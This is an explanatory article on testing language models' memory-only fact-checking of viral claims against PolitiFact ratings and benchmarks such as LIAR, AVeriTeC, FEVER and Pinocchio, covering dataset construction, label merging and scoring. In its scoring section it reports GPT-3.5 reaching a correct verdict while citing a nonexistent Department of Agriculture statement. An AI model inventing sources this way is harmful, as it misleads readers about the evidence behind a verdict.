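# Can language models check viral claims from memory and common sense?

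## What is being asked, and why viral claims are hard to check

Fact-checking is the branch of journalism in which a reporter investigates a statement circulating in public and publishes a judgement of its accuracy, with the evidence. PolitiFact, which a Florida newspaper started in 2007 and the nonprofit Poynter Institute now owns, concentrates on American politics. Snopes looks into rumours and memes, and Full Fact does similar work from London.

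Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. That text includes newspapers, encyclopedias, government reports and some of the fact-checkers' own articles. Researchers have therefore tested whether a model shown a claim without any evidence reaches the same verdict as the fact-checkers.

Language models are attractive for fact-checking mostly because of scale. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2024), a review of 199 papers, describes manual fact-checking as costly and hard to expand, while the volume of online content keeps growing in many languages. It also describes fact-checking as a way of assessing claims through "external evidence and transparent reasoning". The experiment differs from that practice because a model that sees only the claim has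 no external evidence. Its answers can draw only on what it learned in training and on judgments of what is likely.

### How a fact-checker reaches a verdict

PolitiFact cannot check everything, and *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter* explains how its journalists choose which statements to check. They read transcripts, speeches, press releases and campaign brochures, watch television, scan social media and take suggestions from readers. Then they ask whether a statement rests on a verifiable fact, whether it seems misleading or sounds wrong, whether it is significant, whether others are likely to repeat it, and whether a typical person would wonder if it is true. They do not check opinions, and they allow politicians some hyperbole.

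This filter affects any test built from the ratings. Statements that are obviously true, or that nobody would repeat, rarely get through it. PolitiFact also more often checks people who repeatedly make misleading statements. So the share of falsehoods among its checks is a poor guide to the share in public speech, and the remaining claims should include many that an ordinary reader can't clearly judge by how plausible they sound.

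According to PolitiFact, a reporter who has a claim to check looks for data, then contacts the speaker and outside experts. This often means tracing a figure or a piece of footage to where it first appeared. According to Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact checking*, PolitiFact encourages its writers to look for nonpartisan data, such as figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics or the Congressional Budget Office. Interviews are on the record, and every article ends with a list of sources so that readers can judge the ruling for themselves.

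*How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings*, from WRAL, a North Carolina broadcaster that works with PolitiFact, describes how a small committee decides each rating. The reporter suggests a rating and settles it with an assigning editor, who takes the article to two more editors. The four of them discuss whether the statement is literally true, whether it can be read another way, whether the speaker gave evidence for it, and how PolitiFact has handled similar statements. The three editors then vote, and two votes decide the rating.

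They choose among six ratings. The meanings below follow the wording that DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave to the 15 models they tested in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. The last column shows how many claims have each rating in the sample of 6,137 they used to compare those models.

| Rating | Meaning | Claims in the sample |
|---|---|---|
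| True | Accurate, with nothing significant left out | 639 |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but in need of clarification or further information | 910 |
| Half True | Partly accurate, but omits important details or removes context | 907 |
| Mostly False | Has some truth in it, but leaves out critical facts that would change the impression | 929 |
| False | Not accurate | 1,931 |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous as well | 821 |

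PolitiFact says its scale is meant to reflect the "relative accuracy" of a statement. The top four ratings all depend on what the speaker left out and what impression the omission creates. Two people can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree on the rating, which is presumably why the editors consult their own precedents. To reproduce the rating, a model has to get the facts right and also predict how this particular newsroom separates one rating from another.

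### Memory, common sense and the Wikipedia assumption

A model's parametric knowledge is what it holds in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and can use without looking anything up. For example, a model has seen so many sentences linking Mogadishu to Somalia that "yes" becomes the likely continuation when someone asks whether there is a capital called Mogadishu, even though the weights contain no database-style entry for that fact. *Towards Understanding Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that facts stored this way can be learned wrongly in training and can go out of date. Nobody can simply open the model and look for the wrong or outdated facts, so one has to ask it questions to find out what it holds.

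Common sense is everyday understanding of how people, things and institutions behave. It helps people judge whether a claim is plausible without looking anything up. For example, most people would doubt that a village of 900 people has 40 hospitals. In a language model, common sense blurs into parametric knowledge because both come from the same training text. The distinction is still useful because parametric knowledge can include facts about the particular case, while common sense is about what such cases are usually like.

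Hu and colleagues built Pinocchio, a set of 20,713 questions, to test both memory and common sense. Much of it comes from Wikipedia. One group of questions uses sentences from FEVER, a dataset of claims that human annotators wrote from Wikipedia articles. Claims like these, written from an encyclopedia or checked against one, are called encyclopedia claims. Another group uses fact-checked claims, which circulated in public before professional fact-checkers investigated and rated them. Hu and colleagues included these because the other tests assume that Wikipedia has all the essential facts, while viral claims often require facts from various other sources and "common sense and worldly knowledge". They wanted to test whether a model can "effectively integrate diverse types and sources of knowledge acquired during training".

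One question asks whether gas prices had gone up 99 percent since Barack Obama became president, the largest increase since Jimmy Carter. The expected answer is "No". An encyclopedia is unlikely to contain that claim or its denial. Checking it requires a series of gas prices, a starting month, the same series for every president between Carter and Obama, and a judgment about whether the low point of a recession is a fair place to start.

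Researchers usually give a model such claims in a memory-only test, where it sees no evidence and cannot search. Papers also call this closed-book, zero-shot or retrieval-free testing. When DeVerna and colleagues tested models without a search tool, each prompt contained the claim, the name of whoever made it, and the six ratings with their meanings. They added a seventh option, "Not enough information", so the model could decline to call the claim true or false.

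### From a city on a map to a video of Elon Musk

The claim that Mogadishu is in Somalia can be checked against one sentence in one Wikipedia article. It has only one reading, the answer has not changed in living memory, and it can't be half true. Who said it and why don't matter. A model that gets it wrong in a memory-only test is just missing the fact.

DeVerna and colleagues illustrate the PolitiFact archive with four claims, none of which is so simple. The closest is Representative Sara Jacobs's statement on December 18, 2024 that the government shutdowns of 2013 and 2018 "cost our economy billions of dollars each". Sherman and Jacobson (2024), in *Fact-check*, rated it True a day later. Their main evidence had been public for years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the five-week shutdown of 2018–19 reduced output by $11 billion over the following two quarters, $3 billion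 of it permanently. Moody's Analytics put the loss from the 16-day shutdown of 2013 at $20 billion. PolitiFact had also already given a True rating to a 2014 statement by Senator Rand Paul that closing the government cost more than keeping it open.

A model trained on news text up to 2023 could have memorized all of this, and would then only have to compare two figures with the word "billions". Common sense is a poor guide here, because closing offices sounds like it saves money. Someone who recalls that federal workers later receive pay for the days they missed, and that closed national parks bring in no visitors, will lean the other way but still won't know the amount. The reporters' new work was mainly interviews, which raised the possible objection that a loss in one quarter can be partly made up in a later one. The claim still holds for 2018–19, since the permanent loss alone was $3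 billion. But memory is no use if the claim is about a shutdown a few years later. When *How much could the federal shutdown cost?* (Jacobson, 2025) examined the October 2025 shutdown, the shutdown was a month old and still running, so no final figure existed.

A Facebook post of July 8, 2024 made a different sort of claim, that every McDonald's french fry comes from potatoes grown on Bill Gates' farmland. Tuquero (2024), in *No, McDonald's french fries don't all come from potatoes grown on Bill Gates' farms*, rated it False. The claim is partly based on fact, since Gates owns 100 Circle Farms in Washington state, which McDonald's names as a supplier. But McDonald's also names two other American potato growers on its website, and its British arm reports at least 110 suppliers in Britain.

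Common sense helps a lot here. A chain that sells fries on several continents is very unlikely to buy all its potatoes from one landowner, and the words "every single" and "exclusively" make the claim doubtful without looking up any farms. Memory might help even more, because it could contain the verdict. Full Fact's *McDonald's french fries do not all come from Bill Gates* checked almost the same post in September 2023, when one copy had already been shared more than 24,000 times, and Snopes published its own article the following March. If a model's training text ran into the spring of 2024, it could have included two fact-checks of the rumour before PolitiFact wrote a third. How often models get answers right this way has to be measured. The details took investigation: the names of the other growers, the lack of any evidence connecting them with Gates, and an email exchange with a clerk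 in a county treasurer's office, which Tuquero lists among the sources. Even with all this, the choice between False and Mostly False is harder, because the post had an element of truth in it and a reasonable person who knew all the facts might have picked the milder rating.

In a speech on June 23, 2023, former Vice President Mike Pence said that American abortion law was closer to the laws of China and North Korea than to those of western Europe. PolitiFact gave this the milder rating, Mostly False, in *Are US abortion laws really more like China and North Korea than Europe?* (Putterman, 2023), which lists 30 sources, including four interviews. The comparison has some basis, since many European countries stop abortion on request at 12 to 15 weeks, while at least six American states, including Colorado and Oregon, did not explicitly prohibit it at any stage. But 25 states had banned abortion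 or tightened their rules since the Supreme Court left the matter to them in 2022, and many others set the limit at viability, about 24 weeks, as Britain and the Netherlands do. European laws also tend to come with public funding and with exceptions that many American states lack, for mental health or for hardship over income and housing.

A model could have nearly all of that in memory and still be unable to identify which laws to compare. The United States has no single abortion law, and Pence did not say which states or European countries he was comparing. Putterman had to ask the campaign, which pointed to the states with the loosest rules.

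Memory could also do harm in this case. An earlier PolitiFact article listed six countries that allowed abortion after five months of pregnancy, including China, North Korea and the United States. Anyone relying on that count would think Pence's comparison fairly well founded. Putterman found that the reports supporting this view were out of date. According to Radio Free Asia, North Korean authorities began issuing directives in 2015 that barred doctors from performing abortions, and in 2021 China's State Council called for fewer abortions that were not medically necessary. Common sense might make a reader wary when a politician picks two authoritarian states for effect, but the reader can't work out current North Korean law from it. Even Putterman could find out only so much about that law, and got no reply after asking the United Nations about a 1950 North Korean criminal code.

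The remaining claim is about a video posted on Instagram on July 3, 2024, and captioned as showing Elon Musk saying that Oreos are "satanic". In it, Musk seems to tell the podcaster Joe Rogan that the pattern on the cookie includes a satanic cross. *Get behind me, misinformation about Oreos* (O'Rourke, 2024) rated the claim Pants on Fire. The sound did not match the movement of the speakers' mouths. O'Rourke traced the footage of Musk to a May 2020 interview and checked the key moments YouTube lists for it, which include ice fishing and handwashing but not cookies. O'Rourke also searched for news reports of the remark and found none.

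A model that receives only text cannot inspect the clip, which contains the best evidence. It may remember much of the 2020 interview, but no model retains every line of a long podcast, so failing to recall a remark is weak evidence that nobody made it. Common sense works rather well here, because a wild statement by a celebrity in a clip of unknown origin is quite likely fake. The speaker's name in the prompt may also help, since DeVerna and colleagues included PolitiFact's description of the source, which in this case was "Viral image". The wording could still mislead a model, because the claim is close to true if taken literally, as a video in which Musk appears to say this does exist. To rate the claim Pants on Fire, a model has to interpret "shows" as the fact-checkers did, as an assertion that the conversation took place.

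### When common sense points the wrong way

A sceptical reader with no special knowledge would have judged the french fry and Oreo claims roughly correctly. Claims that the same reader would get wrong are easy to find, and one closely resembles the french fry post. In another version of the meme, the only claim is that Gates owns land in Washington state on which farmers grow potatoes for McDonald's fries. Snopes called this "a factual statement". Gates bought the land through holding companies in 2018, and the farm on it is a significant supplier.

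To most people this will sound like another made-up story about Gates and food. Tuquero mentions three that PolitiFact had already debunked: that Gates tweeted about adding vaccines to the food supply, that "mRNA fake salt" would replace ordinary salt, and that a study found Gates-funded lab-grown meat to cause "turbo cancer". Someone who disbelieved every claim about Gates and food would have been right about those three but wrong about this one. Only a land purchase record and a supplier's name on a company website distinguish the true version from the false ones. The two potato claims also differ by just a few words, so a model that merely associates Gates, McDonald's and potatoes with a debunked rumour is likely to reject both.

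The opposite error is probably more common, because most false claims do not sound strange. An Instagram video in October 2022 claimed that McDonald's uses potatoes sprayed with a highly toxic pesticide named Monitor. This sounds plausible because farmers spray potatoes, some pesticides are toxic, and McDonald's buys many potatoes. Nguyen (2022), in *The pesticide Monitor hasn't been used on potatoes since 2009*, rated the claim False because the United States ended all uses of Monitor in 2009. A model trained on older farming text might correctly recall that growers once sprayed potatoes with Monitor and approve the claim for that reason.

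Full Fact looked into the same rumour and found that the European Union had not approved the pesticide's active ingredient, methamidophos, since 2008. McDonald's in the United States confirmed that its potatoes had been free of Monitor for "several years". Full Fact told readers it could not establish whether growers elsewhere in the world still use the pesticide, so part of the claim remained open even after a careful investigation.

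Claims about pictures and videos often sound ordinary too. Tuquero rated False a June 7, 2026 post that presented a video as footage of an earthquake in the Philippines that month. Earthquakes are frequent there and people film them. One can learn whether this clip shows that earthquake only from the clip and its history, not from general knowledge.

### How to read the scores

Researchers who test a model on hundreds or thousands of such claims need a single number to summarize the results, and their choice of measure can greatly change how well the model appears to perform.

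Accuracy is the share of claims on which the model's rating matches the fact-checkers' verdict. Suppose a model rates the shutdown claim True, the french fry claim False, the Pence claim False and the Oreo claim Pants on Fire. It matches PolitiFact on three of the four, an accuracy of 75 percent. Its one error is on the Pence claim, which PolitiFact rated Mostly False, one step from False. Accuracy would still be 75 percent if the model had rated that claim True, because the measure ignores how far a wrong rating is from the verdict.

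An accuracy figure means little without the majority baseline, which is the score from always giving the most common label. Of the 3,582 PolitiFact questions in Pinocchio, the right answer is "yes" for 986, "no" for 1,987 and "not sure enough" for 609, so always answering "no" scores 55 percent. In the six-rating sample of DeVerna and colleagues, the most common label is False, which applies to 1,931 of 6,137 claims, so always answering False scores 31 percent. An accuracy of 45 percent would therefore be worse than the baseline in Pinocchio but clearly better than the baseline in the other sample.

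Macro F1 makes it harder to score well by leaning on the commonest label. For each label one computes precision (of the claims to which the model gave this label, the share that deserved it) and recall (of the claims that deserved it, the share to which the model gave it). F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. In the six-rating sample, the program that always answers False has a precision of 0.31 and a recall of 1 on the label False, which gives an F1 of 0.48. Its F1 on each of the other five labels is 0, so its macro F1 is 0.48 divided by six, or 0.08. On the PolitiFact part of Pinocchio, which has three labels, always answering "no" gives an F1 of 0.71 on that label and a macro F1 of 0.24. Papers report macro F1 either as a fraction or multiplied by 100,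 so 0.24 and 24 are the same score.

PolitiFact never rates a claim "Not enough information," so DeVerna and colleagues leave that answer out of their average. A model that gives it lowers its recall on the correct rating but not its precision on any rating. In Pinocchio, the corresponding answer is one of the three labels, so it can be correct.

Some methods give each claim a suspicion score instead of a label. Researchers evaluate these methods with ROC-AUC, the chance that a random false claim gets a higher score than a random true one. Suppose a method that judges by plausibility gives two false claims, the Oreo video and the pesticide claim, scores of 0.9 and 0.4. It gives two true claims, Gates's potato farm and the cost of the shutdowns, scores of 0.6 and 0.1. Of the four pairs of one false and one true claim, the method ranks three correctly and wrongly puts the pesticide claim below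 the potato farm, so its ROC-AUC is 75%. Guessing gives 50% on average and a perfect ranking gives 100%, whatever the mix of true and false claims. Even when ROC-AUC is high, researchers still have to choose the score above which to call a claim false.

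## How fact-checkers' ratings are turned into test questions

Each of these measures needs an answer key. For viral claims, researchers take it from fact-checkers' archives, whose articles were written for readers rather than for testing software. The researchers collect the articles, extract the claim, speaker, date and verdict from each, usually merge the ratings into fewer labels, and choose or balance the claims. They then score a model's answers against the verdicts. Each step affects what the final score means.

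### Collecting the archive

The simplest method is to copy claims and their ratings from one fact-checking organisation's website. Wang (2017) collected 12,836 PolitiFact statements, mostly from 2007 to 2016, and released them as LIAR in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*. Earlier public collections had at most a few hundred claims, too few to train a program on. Misra published a larger PolitiFact file in 2022. According to *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025), it has 21,152 entries with eight fields each, including the verdict, the speaker, the dates of the statement and the check, and the type of source, such as a speech or social media.

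DeVerna and colleagues copied all 25,224 items on PolitiFact's list up to October 2024. They removed 298 from the Flip-O-Meter, a separate scale for whether a politician has changed position, along with 55 Spanish-language checks and 260 whose articles they could not summarize. To save money, they then sampled half of each year's claims and used about half of that sample for the more expensive models. The table of ratings above covers the 6,137 claims that remained in this smaller sample after some technical failures.

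For *MultiFC*, Augenstein, Lioma and colleagues (2019) tried to collect claims from all 38 active English-language fact-checking sites on two public lists. Their software failed on ten sites and some others published no ratings, so the collection covers 26.

Newer collections rely on ClaimReview, a set of machine-readable tags that fact-checkers attach to their articles. Google and the Duke Reporters' Lab, a journalism research centre, created the tags in 2015. The Lab's *What exactly is the Fact-Check Insights dataset?* includes an entry for PolitiFact's check of Taylor Swift's statement that Marsha Blackburn voted against renewing the Violence Against Women Act. The entry gives the claim's wording, the article's date and web address, and the organisation's name.

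*X-FACT* (Gupta and Srikumar, 2021) used Google's search tool for fact-checks to find claims in languages other than English. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) started with 8,000 English articles from a similar Google service. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) combined *X-FACT* with ClaimReview entries from later years.

| Collection | Compiled by | Claims | Source | Languages | Labels |
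|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR | Wang | 12,836 | PolitiFact | English | 6 |
| PolitiFact dataset | Misra | 21,152 | PolitiFact | English | 6 |
| MultiFC | Augenstein and colleagues | 34,918 | 26 sites | English | 165 |
| X-Fact | Gupta and Srikumar | 31,189 | 85 sites, of which they dropped at least 54 | 25, none of them English | 7 |
| AVeriTeC | Schlichtkrull and colleagues | 4,568 | 50 organisations, 2020–2021 | English | 4 |
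| Multilingual set | Saju and colleagues | 61,514 | X-Fact and ClaimReview, 2007–2024 | 30 | 5 |

These collections stay in use for years. *SEEK* (2026), for example, tests a multilingual fact-checking method on X-Fact.

MultiFC and X-Fact leave out fact-checkers who explain claims at length but don't rate them. English-language collections also lean towards the United States, which is the most relevant location for 1,937 of the 4,568 AVeriTeC claims. *Give Me More Details* (2023) reports that 58 percent of the web addresses in MultiFC no longer worked about four years after its release, so nobody can now trace much of the evidence for or against those claims.

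### From an article to a sentence

A fact-checking article may deal with several rumours about one event, but a test question has to be a sentence that makes sense without the article. "Unemployment is rising" does not, because it names neither a country nor a year. For AVeriTeC, workers at the data company Appen read each article, picked out the main claims and wrote in the missing context. A second worker then broke the fact-checker's reasoning into questions, answered them from web pages, and gave a verdict. A third worker, who saw only the claim with those questions and answers, gave another verdict. If the two verdicts differed, new workers repeated both stages, and if the verdicts differed again, Schlichtkrull and colleagues discarded the claim. This makes the answer key reliable, but it also removes some of the claims that people find hardest to settle.

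Copied text can also contain the answer. Augenstein and colleagues found that on some sites the first or last sentence of the claim included the rating, and cut it. LIAR could reveal the answer too, because it comes with a count of each speaker's past ratings. Mitt Romney's record, for instance, shows 19 statements rated Pants on Fire and 32 rated False. Wang warns that the count includes the statement under test, so for a speaker whom PolitiFact had checked only once, it would show only that statement's rating.

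Claims about pictures and videos are harder to turn into test questions. Schlichtkrull and colleagues left out any claim that depended on an image, a video or a recording, and Saju and colleagues removed 5,204 such claims. A test built this way wouldn't contain the Oreo video or the Philippine earthquake clip. PolitiFact's archive does contain them, so a text-only model tested on that archive has to rate clips it cannot see. Excluding these claims leaves out a very common kind of viral falsehood, but including them means the test partly measures how suspicious a caption sounds.

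Saju and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to filter out claims that didn't have enough text to check. This removed about 23 percent of the claims. They then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on the rest, so the test may favour claims that such models can easily interpret.

Leaving out the speaker matters when a claim depends on the speaker's reasoning. Schlichtkrull and colleagues discuss the sentence "COVID-19 vaccines may kill sharks". A reader who sees only those words will probably think that sharks are being vaccinated. The claimant meant that making the vaccines requires a chemical from sharks, and a reader who doesn't know this can't find the relevant evidence.

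Some datasets and prompts also omit the date of a claim. One example in X-Fact is a Brazilian politician's statement that "today" social security takes up 57 percent of the budget. The entry gives the date of the fact-check, in May 2018, but not the date of the claim. LIAR has no date field. DeVerna and colleagues recorded the dates but left them out of the prompts in their memory-only tests, so a model had to infer when a statement about "this year" was made.

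### Moving the line between true and false

Fact-checking sites rate claims on different scales. Augenstein and colleagues counted 165 labels, among them "misattributed", "not the whole story" and "grass roots movement!", and could not always tell from the sites' guidelines how one site's labels corresponded to another's. They kept the original labels, and their program learned a numerical representation of each one. It then compared these with a representation of the claim and its evidence, and chose the best fit among the labels used by the site that checked the claim.

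Most other researchers merge the ratings into a common scale. Gupta and Srikumar translated every rating into English and, with the fact-checking organisation Factly, drew up a scale with five levels of truth plus "Unverifiable" and "Other". This took some interpretation. For example, a Brazilian site had rated the social security claim "Exagerado" (exaggerated), and they filed it under "Partly True". The corresponding label in the multilingual set of Saju and colleagues is "Partly False/Misleading", which also includes PolitiFact's Half True claims. Two models that assess a claim the same way could well answer differently if one is offered "Partly True" and the other "Partly False/Misleading".

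Wang also merged Flip-O-Meter ratings into LIAR's truth labels, although they measure whether a politician has changed position, not whether a statement is true. LIAR treats a "full flop" as false, a "half flip" as half true and "no flip" as true. A politician who consistently repeated a mistaken view could therefore be labeled as having said something true.

Merging the ratings into two labels has the largest effect. The table below shows three ways of doing this for the 6,137 claims whose ratings the previous section listed.

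| Ratings counted as true | Share true | Share false | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, Mostly True | 25 percent | 75 percent | 75 percent |
| True, Mostly True, Half True | 40 percent | 60 percent | 60 percent |
| True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False | 55 percent | 45 percent | 55 percent |

The most common label changes from false to true between the second and third rows, as does the label on Mike Pence's claim about abortion laws, which was rated Mostly False. An accuracy of 70 percent beats the baseline in the last two rows but not in the first, even though the claims and verdicts are the same.

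Researchers have used something like the third cut, perverse as it looks. *Experiments with truth using Machine Learning* (2024) grouped LIAR's statements into 9,237 true, 2,507 false and 1,047 "pants-fire". The true group must include Half True and "barely true", LIAR's name for Mostly False, to be that large. *Characteristics of Political Misinformation Over the Past Decade* (2024) put those two ratings in a middle class, and counted 3,353 accurate statements, 4,921 mixed ones and 7,720 pieces of misinformation in PolitiFact's output from 2011 to 2023. So 72 percent of statements count as true in the first study and 21 percent in the second. The samples differ somewhat, but most of the gap comes from how the two studies grouped the ratings.

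In AVeriTeC, the workers' own verdicts replaced the newsrooms'. Workers chose among supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and a fourth label for conflicting evidence or "cherrypicking", meaning statements that are technically true but leave out something important. A model's score therefore measures agreement with people who reconstructed the fact-check, which is slightly different from agreement with the fact-checker.

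### Why "false" dominates, and what balancing does

Journalists mostly check claims they suspect are wrong. Schlichtkrull and colleagues tried to offset this by taking every claim from 2020 and 2021 that fact-checkers in their source had marked true, and a random selection of the rest. Even so, 62 percent of the test claims are refuted and only about 26 percent are supported. When Lu and Setiawan (2026) kept just those two labels for one experiment in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, always answering "refuted" was right 68 percent of the time.

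How often a model's rejections are correct depends on the share of claims that are false, which may be different outside the test. Suppose a model recognises 80 percent of false claims and wrongly rejects 20 percent of true ones. If 62 percent of the claims are false, 87 percent of its rejections are correct. If only 10 percent are false, which may be closer to what an ordinary reader sees, the same model's rejections are correct 31 percent of the time.

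Some researchers balance the labels by throwing claims away. *Experiments with truth using Machine Learning* cut its training data to 839 statements in each class. Gupta and Srikumar removed 54 websites because more than 80 percent of each site's checks had the same label. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) left out social media posts, since PolitiFact had rated most of them as fake, and kept 17,856 claims. These choices are sensible for training a classifier but awkward for testing whether models can check viral claims, because social media posts are an obvious place to find such claims, and a site that rates almost everything "false" quite likely specialises in rumours.

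### Scoring against the verdict

A score counts matching labels, and a model can match a label for poor reasons. Schlichtkrull and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, to rate AVeriTeC claims without any search. It reached a macro F1 of 0.39, compared with about 0.19 for always answering "refuted". One claim was that a cup of dandelion greens provides 535 percent of the daily recommendation of vitamin K and 112 percent of vitamin A. The model correctly labeled the claim supported, but cited a nonexistent statement from the US Department of Agriculture. The real evidence required several sources and a calculation.

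They therefore proposed a stricter score that gives credit for a verdict only if the model's questions and answers sufficiently resemble the ones the annotators wrote. But when two groups of annotators worked on the same 100 claims, their questions and answers scored an average resemblance of 0.22, below the 0.25 a model needs to get credit, often because they had reached the same verdict from different sources.

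A claim's wording can also reveal its label. Gupta and Srikumar trained a small model on the text of X-Fact's claims, without evidence. It reached a macro F1 of 38 on new claims from the same sites, compared with 7 for the majority baseline. On claims from other sites it scored 16, compared with a baseline of 11. The model had apparently learned how particular sites phrase true and false claims, which helps little on other sites.

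### Claims written from Wikipedia

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) avoided most of these problems by having annotators write the claims. They started from random sentences in the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages, turned each sentence into short claims about a single fact, and then altered the claims in six ways: paraphrasing, negating, swapping in a similar thing, swapping in a dissimilar thing, making the claim more general, and making it more specific. Annotators who hadn't seen the original sentence then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or not enough information, and recorded the Wikipedia sentences that supported or refuted it.

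The result was 185,445 claims with three uniform labels. Five annotators independently labelled about 7,500 of them and agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.68, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers can also choose the mix of labels. More than half of the training claims are supported, unlike in a fact-checker's archive, and the test set has equal numbers of each label.

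Checking these claims is arguably closer to question answering than to a fact-checker's work. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis, 2020) calls them "artificially constructed" and gives the example "Rogue appears in Canadian comic books". One could just as well ask which country's comic books feature Rogue and look up the answer, the United States. The claim has no speaker or misleading context, and there is nobody it might fool. *CFEVER* (2024) cites a finding that 87 percent of FEVER claims need only one Wikipedia page to check. Schlichtkrull and colleagues object that such claims are unlike those journalists check, partly because the false ones are just altered true sentences.

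In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) offer a useful general test of whether people would seek the model's answer and act on it, whether the inputs are realistic, and whether the task takes people real effort. The question of whether Rogue appears in Canadian comic books seems to fail the first part, because it's hard to think of anyone who needs the answer.

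In FEVER's defense, Thorne and colleagues distinguish verifying a claim from answering a question. A question usually contains what one needs to find the answer, while the sentence that refutes a claim may concern something the claim never mentions. For example, a sentence about Kauai being Hawaiian can refute "Fiji's largest island is Kauai". *Query Rewriting for Effective Misinformation Discovery* (2022) goes further and argues that results on FEVER should carry over to social media with minor revisions, since the sentences have a similar structure. That seems plausible for finding posts that repeat a claim, which is the paper's subject, but much less so for judging whether a claim is true. The paper acknowledges that negated claims in FEVER are so often the refuted ones that a program reading only the claim could do as well as one that also read the evidence.

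Thorne and colleagues also told FEVER's annotators not to use their own knowledge of the world. Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer, but they were to label "Shakira is Canadian" as not enough information, because she could hold two citizenships. In a memory-only test, a model that answers "false", as nearly any person would, gets that question wrong.

### Verdicts that age

An answer key records what fact-checkers concluded on a certain day. Lu and Setiawan use the claim that COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory to show how this can go wrong. Facebook treated the claim as false in April 2020 and removed posts that repeated it. It began allowing them again on May 27, 2021, because the idea that the virus leaked from a laboratory had started to attract serious attention.

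After the reversal, "false" was no longer a safe answer, although the claim had not been shown to be true. A model scored against a verdict from early 2020 might therefore lose a point for saying that the evidence was inconclusive. When a story has a clear ending, a model trained on later text can also get the answer right by recalling the outcome instead of weighing what anyone could have known at the time. This second problem is a form of leakage, in which the model has information that was not available when the claim was made. AVeriTeC's claims all date from 2020 and 2021, when knowledge about the pandemic was changing quickly, so the collection is probably more exposed to both problems than most.

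Schlichtkrull and colleagues tried to prevent leakage by putting the latest claims in the test set, so that a model with an earlier training cutoff could not have been trained on text about them. The test set ends in December 2021, so this no longer prevents leakage for models trained on text from 2022 or later.

### How much of a verdict is judgment

Even on the day it appears, a verdict is partly a judgment. Saju and colleagues, drawing on a critique of fact-checking by Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler, note that a claim can be technically accurate and still mislead, and that ratings like Half True are ambiguous when a statement has several parts. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) includes an example of such a statement. Bernie Sanders said in 2022 that the United States spends almost three times as much per person on health care as Britain and 50 percent more than France, and PolitiFact rated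 the whole sentence Half True. If one comparison is accurate and the other isn't, the fact-checker has to judge how much weight to give each.

One reply is that fact-checkers publish their reasoning, and people who read it usually accept the rating. Wang checked a sample of about 200 PolitiFact reports and agreed with the reporters' ratings at a kappa of 0.82. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a well-argued report is likely to persuade someone who has just read it.

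Claims that several organisations checked are a better test. Augenstein and colleagues found 202 duplicate claims in MultiFC, of which 69 (34 percent) had different labels. They examined these by hand and found that most came from different websites and that the labels differed little in practice, with "Not true" against "Mostly False" being typical. So organisations seem to agree fairly well on whether a claim is broadly true or false, but much less well on the exact label. The sample is small, though, and includes only claims with matching wording, which may be easier to agree on.

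AVeriTeC allows a rough estimate of how high a score can reasonably go. A second set of annotators worked through 100 of its claims again, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues report a kappa of 0.62 between the two sets. Their version of kappa assumes that chance agreement on four labels is one in four, so the annotators gave the same verdict on

0.25 + 0.62 × 0.75 ≈ 0.71

or about 71 percent of the claims. If both sets were equally reliable and rarely made the same mistake, each was right about 84 percent of the time, since 0.84 × 0.84 is roughly 0.71. A model that never made a mistake would then still match the answer key on only about 84 percent of claims. The estimate rests on just 100 claims and on people who weren't trained journalists, and a professional newsroom may well be more consistent. But a memory-only model that scored 95 percent on such a test would almost certainly be picking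 up something other than the truth of the claims.

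## The Pinocchio benchmark's test of viral claims against Wikipedia claims

Researchers first tested fact-checking from a model's memory on encyclopedia claims, whose correct answers are clearer. *Language Models as Fact Checkers?* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2020) examined whether a language model alone could do the work of a FEVER system, which normally searches Wikipedia for evidence. Hu and colleagues (2023) then gave one set of models both FEVER and PolitiFact claims in the same format. The models in both experiments came out between 2018 and 2023, so their scores are out of date. But the scores were low partly because of the test itself, which would also limit a better model.

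### Filling in a missing word

Lee and colleagues used BERT, a 2018 Google model that guesses hidden words in a text. They hid one word of a claim and counted the claim as supported if BERT's best guess matched that word, and as refuted if it didn't. For example, they hid "Virginia" in the claim that Thomas Jefferson founded the University of Virginia after retiring. BERT guessed "Virginia", so the claim counted as supported. Two people with a background in language processing chose which word to hide in 50 random FEVER claims, and the resulting verdicts were right 55 percent of the time on average.

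They then ran a mechanical version that hid the last word of each claim in the full dataset. On supported claims, it had a precision of 56 percent and an F1 of 59 percent. These scores are weak, although the researchers took them as a sign that the idea could work. More than half of FEVER's training claims are supported, so a program that called every claim supported would have about the same precision on a similar mix of claims, and an F1 of at least 67 percent.

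Their full system did better. It hid the last name mentioned in the claim, had BERT fill the gap, and passed the claim and the completed sentence to software that compares two sentences. A small classifier trained on FEVER then chose among the three labels. On a test set with equal numbers of each label, where random guessing would score 33 percent, the system scored 49 percent. The FEVER organisers' baseline, which searches Wikipedia, scored about the same at 48.8 percent, but the best entry in their 2018 competition reached 68 percent. A version of BERT trained directly on the claims, without the gap-filling step, scored 57 percent. Some of that accuracy may come from wording, since negated claims in FEVER often carry the label "refuted".

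The system was worst at identifying claims labeled "not enough information", with an F1 of 24 percent. This isn't surprising, because BERT always fills the gap, whether or not it has seen the fact.

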